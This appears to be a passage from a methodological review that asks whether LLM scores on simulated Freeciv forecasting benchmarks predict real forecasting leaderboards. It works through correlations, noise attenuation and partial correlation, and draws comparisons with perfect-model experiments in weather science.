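Lee and colleagues compared 30 models' Brier scores on yes/no questions in ForecastBench-Sim with their scores on ForecastBench's dataset questions. The rank correlation was 0.43, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. With 30 models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.7, so the agreement could be weak or strong. The correlation was 0.63 for simulated questions about outcomes 30 turns ahead, 0.17 at 150 turns and 0.48 at 210.

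Li and colleagues combined all their CivWorldBench tasks into one index and compared it with four real leaderboard tracks, including one from Prophet Arena, a live forecasting benchmark. The intervals in the table are approximate.

| Real leaderboard track | Models | Correlation | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, main | 4 | 0.86 to 0.88 | −0.56 to 1.00 | 0.08 to 0.13 |
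| ForecastBench, preliminary | 5 | 0.93 | 0.27 to 1.00 | 0.025 |
| Metaculus FutureEval | 5 | 0.95 | 0.45 to 1.00 | 0.017 |
| Prophet Arena | 6 | 0.79 | −0.07 to 0.98 | 0.067 |

The main ForecastBench track has a range of values because some models had several entries. With only four models, its result could not have been significant at the 5% level, however well the scores agreed. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, and two of these (the same order and its exact reverse) are as extreme as perfect agreement, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/24, or 0.083.

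Pooling the four tracks gives a correlation of 0.73 (p = 0.009), which is good evidence of some relationship, but the pooled test includes only ten different models.

A few weak models can also produce a high correlation. On the main ForecastBench track, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 scored within a point of each other, and Gemma 4 31B was about four points behind. Without Gemma, the correlation falls to as low as 0.46. The simulated index clearly separates strong models from weak ones, but someone choosing a forecaster usually needs to compare the strong ones.

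### Forecasting skill or general ability

More capable models tend to do better at most tasks, so scores on two benchmarks can correlate even if neither measures forecasting in particular. Li and colleagues argue that their index does measure forecasting, because it correlates more strongly with the real leaderboards than with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a measure of general capability (0.76). But these correlations cover different sets of models. A fairer test would compare how well the simulated index and the capability index predict real forecasting scores for the same models, and the paper's figures allow that comparison.

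| Real leaderboard track | Models | Simulated index | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, main | 4 | 0.86 to 0.88 | 0.99 |
| ForecastBench, preliminary | 4 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Metaculus FutureEval | 5 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Prophet Arena | 3 | 0.51 | −0.65 |

The capability index did better on three of the four tracks, and the fourth has only three models. These samples are too small to show that the capability index is the better predictor, but they don't support the claim that the simulated index measures something more specific. The two indexes have a correlation of 0.95 across the five FutureEval models, so they are hard to distinguish with these data.

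Li and colleagues also point out that scores on hidden personalities and rules are almost unrelated to general capability, with rank correlations of 0.07 and 0.15. Those tasks seem to measure something other than general capability, but it could be skill at Freeciv, or mostly noise. Kimi K3 ranked personalities no better than chance and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked them best of the unassisted models, yet both scored 12.93 on FutureEval.

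ForecastBench-Sim raises the same problem with more models. Its scores have a correlation of 0.48 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, another measure of general capability, and Lee and colleagues report a correlation of 0.68 between that index and ForecastBench. The partial correlation estimates how much the simulated and real scores agree once general capability is held fixed:

(0.43 − 0.48 × 0.68) / √((1 − 0.48²)(1 − 0.68²)) = 0.16

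This is approximate, because the three correlations cover slightly different sets of models. Detecting a partial correlation of 0.16 with 80% power would take about 300 models, so these data can't show whether the simulated forecasts add anything.

The reading checks, which cover only facts stated in the report, are a useful control. Scores on them correlated with general capability at 0.55, slightly higher than the 0.48 for the forecasting questions. An evaluator should therefore test whether forecasting scores in the simulated world predict real-world forecasting scores any better than reading-check scores do.

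### How noise lowers the correlation

Luck in either benchmark makes their rankings agree less than the underlying skills do. Charles Spearman worked out the size of this effect, called attenuation, in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two sets of scores. Reliability is the share of the variance between models that does not come from luck, like B in the earlier shrinkage formula.

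Suppose real differences between models on a live leaderboard have a standard deviation of 0.010 in Brier score, and luck adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.008. The leaderboard's reliability is then 0.010²/(0.010² + 0.008²) = 0.61. If the simulated scores have a reliability of 0.80 and the true correlation between simulated and live skill is 0.80, the observed correlation will be about 0.80 × √(0.61 × 0.80) = 0.56. Even a simulated score that measured real forecasting skill perfectly would correlate at only √0.61 = 0.78 with this leaderboard.

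Luck particularly affects the scores of recently added models. Bastani and colleagues found that ForecastBench needs around 50 days of forecasts to estimate a model's performance reliably, so it lists a model only after that period.

To estimate reliability, an evaluator can split the questions in half, score every model on each half, and calculate the correlation h between the two sets of scores. The reliability of the full set is then 2h/(1 + h), so a correlation of 0.6 between halves implies a reliability of 0.75. The halves should contain different simulated worlds or different periods of real time. If one war affects questions in both halves, luck in forecasting it will look like a real difference between models.

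Dividing an observed correlation by √(R₁ × R₂) estimates the true correlation. With the reliabilities in the example, the 0.43 for ForecastBench-Sim would become about 0.62. The correction assumes that the errors in the two sets of scores are independent, and *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that it is only approximate for rank correlations like the 0.43.

General capability correlates more strongly with the real leaderboard (0.68) than the simulated scores do (0.43). Noise in the simulated scores could explain this gap, but noise in the real leaderboard can't, because it lowers both correlations by the same factor. If the capability index had no noise, and the simulated scores would predict the leaderboard equally well without theirs, a reliability of (0.43/0.68)² = 0.40 in the simulated scores would produce the gap. Reliability that low is possible with only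 11 worlds, and adding more would test whether noise is the explanation.

The correction can go badly wrong when the reliabilities are poorly estimated. Li and Ni (2026) applied it to two measures of how hard images are to classify in *Measured or Real?*, and got correlations above 1 in absolute value for 70 of 100 types of image. They recommend correcting only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then dividing by the upper ends of their confidence intervals. In a simulation with 500 items, this more than halved the mean squared error compared with no correction. Five models on a leaderboard are far too few to correct a correlation this way.

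### A finding that carried over

A simulation can also reveal a specific weakness that researchers then look for in real data. Merrill and colleagues found in simulation that more capable models made worse long-range numerical forecasts when fast growth might reverse. They then showed real series to as many as 30 models without saying what the numbers measured. More capable models again had worse CRPS, with rank correlations of −0.54 for COVID-19 cases in 60 countries, −0.67 for house prices in 19 American cities and −0.59 for 12 episodes of hyperinflation.

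They had chosen those series because they knew a reversal had occurred. Measles was a fairer test because they used every American season from 1928 to 1962 with enough data. The correlation 20 weeks ahead was −0.41. They had also predicted in advance that the problem would appear only when growth was accelerating and might reverse. Influenza, which grew less explosively, showed no such pattern.

People usually say what a forecast is about when they ask for one, and including that information in the prompt changed some of the results. When the prompt named the country and start date of the COVID-19 series, more capable models did better, with a correlation of 0.39. Identifying the hyperinflation series made no difference. The weakness therefore exists outside the simulator, but how much it matters in practice depends on the subject and the prompt.

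### What could break the link

Both Freeciv benchmarks use the same game engine with simplified rules, though Li and colleagues included 250 worlds with different combinations of rules, map sizes and difficulty. When forecasting quantities, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.27 in the standard worlds and 0.29 in the varied ones, while Gemma 4 31B fell from 0.21 to 0.13. A stronger check would use several different kinds of simulator, such as the epidemic and social simulations that Lee and colleagues suggest adding. If models ranked similarly in all of them after adjusting for general capability, a shared forecasting skill would be more plausible.

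The opponents in Freeciv follow scripts, whereas people in real politics and markets adapt to each other. An evaluator could replace some of the scripted civilizations with human players or language models and see whether the ranking changes. This is practical because Li and colleagues already had a language model play in 76 worlds to test whether forecasts improved its decisions. The forecasters should not be the same models as the players, as a model may predict its own behaviour more accurately.

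A model may also do well because it already knows the game. Freeciv's rules and code are public, so a model that learned more about them in training could look like a better forecaster. To check for this, an evaluator can invent new rules, such as a different formula for city growth, and let their effects show in the reports. Models that rely on memorized rules should then do worse than those that learn from the evidence. The evaluator can also give every model the same manual. If the ranking then changes a lot, the original scores partly reflected knowledge of the game.

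In the simulated tests, forecasters receive a finished report, but real forecasters have to find their own evidence. *FUTURESIM* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters by replaying real news from January to March 2026. AI agents searched an archive of about seven million articles and answered 330 questions, naming the possible outcomes themselves. GPT-5.5's top answer was right 24.8% of the time when new articles arrived each day, and 17.9% when none did. In a separate test one day before each question resolved, the model was twice as accurate when it ran its own searches as when it was given the results of a single search.

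The correlation of 0.43 does not show whether skill at finding evidence carries over, because the ForecastBench entries in that comparison had no access to news either. An evaluator should compare simulated scores with the real-world scores of systems that can search. The simulator could also scatter its evidence across thousands of invented documents, so that models have to look for it.

Goel and colleagues prefer replaying real events to designing worlds because replays keep the real rules and people. They call the dynamics of designed worlds "imperfect proxies for societal evolution". *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) reports that scores on past questions were consistent with live ones. However, the comparison was with a single weekly round, and live scores varied noticeably from week to week.

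Finally, any link between skill in the simulator and skill elsewhere may weaken once developers train on the simulator. They can generate as many games as they like, and a system could become excellent at forecasting Freeciv without getting better at anything else. An evaluator can keep a second simulator secret and check whether improvements on the public one carry over to it.

The most direct test is to predict real rankings in advance. Before any of the real questions resolve, the evaluator publishes two rankings of a set of new models, one based on their simulated scores and one based on general capability alone. Publishing first also prevents the evaluator from making choices after seeing the data. Li and colleagues fixed the weights in their index before testing four additional models, but after inspecting existing results, they refined the rules for which leaderboard entries counted.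 An advance test with 30 new models would have about an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.5.

### What weather science can and cannot teach

Weather and climate researchers have long tested forecasting methods on simulated worlds. In a "perfect model" experiment, they treat one run of a simulator as the truth and try to forecast it. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) tested AI weather models this way, deliberately adding errors to their starting conditions. The simulator is deterministic and would forecast itself perfectly from an exact start, so the size of those errors was an important choice. The study treated forecasting real weather as a separate step that required correcting for differences between the simulated and real atmospheres.

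Climate researchers have another reason to use such tests, since they can't wait decades to score a forecast. *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026) trains a forecasting system on a climate model's simulation of the past and tests it on the same model's simulation of the future. A system that fails has not learned how the simulated climate responds to new conditions, but even a system that passes could be wrong about the Earth if the climate model is wrong.

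Real forecasters never have a "perfect model". *Initial Distribution Spread* (2012) explains that a real weather model only approximates the atmosphere and may not use the right variables to describe it. Wheatcroft adds that every forecaster is imperfect in practice, so which one ranks best can depend on the proper score used. A simulated test can therefore show that a scoring method works as intended without showing which forecaster is best for real decisions.

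A forecasting method that fails in a weather simulator will probably fail in the real atmosphere too, because the two share much of their physics. A language model's failure at Freeciv is weaker evidence that it would fail at forecasting real politics, because the game has far less in common with politics and the model may not know how the game works.

Meteorologists also use synthetic observations to judge whether a proposed satellite would improve forecasts. They calculate what the satellite would measure in a simulated atmosphere, add realistic errors, and feed the results to a forecasting model. Ideally, a different model generates the simulated atmosphere, because forecasts look too good when the same model does both. To check the method, they repeat it with an existing instrument and compare the simulated benefit with the benefit in real forecasts.

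An evaluator could check a simulated benchmark in the same way, by testing whether a change to the forecasters helps equally on simulated and real questions. For example, Goel and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 became more accurate on real news questions with more reasoning effort, up to the second-highest setting. If extra reasoning made no difference in the simulated world, the simulator would be a poor guide to how much reasoning to use on real questions.
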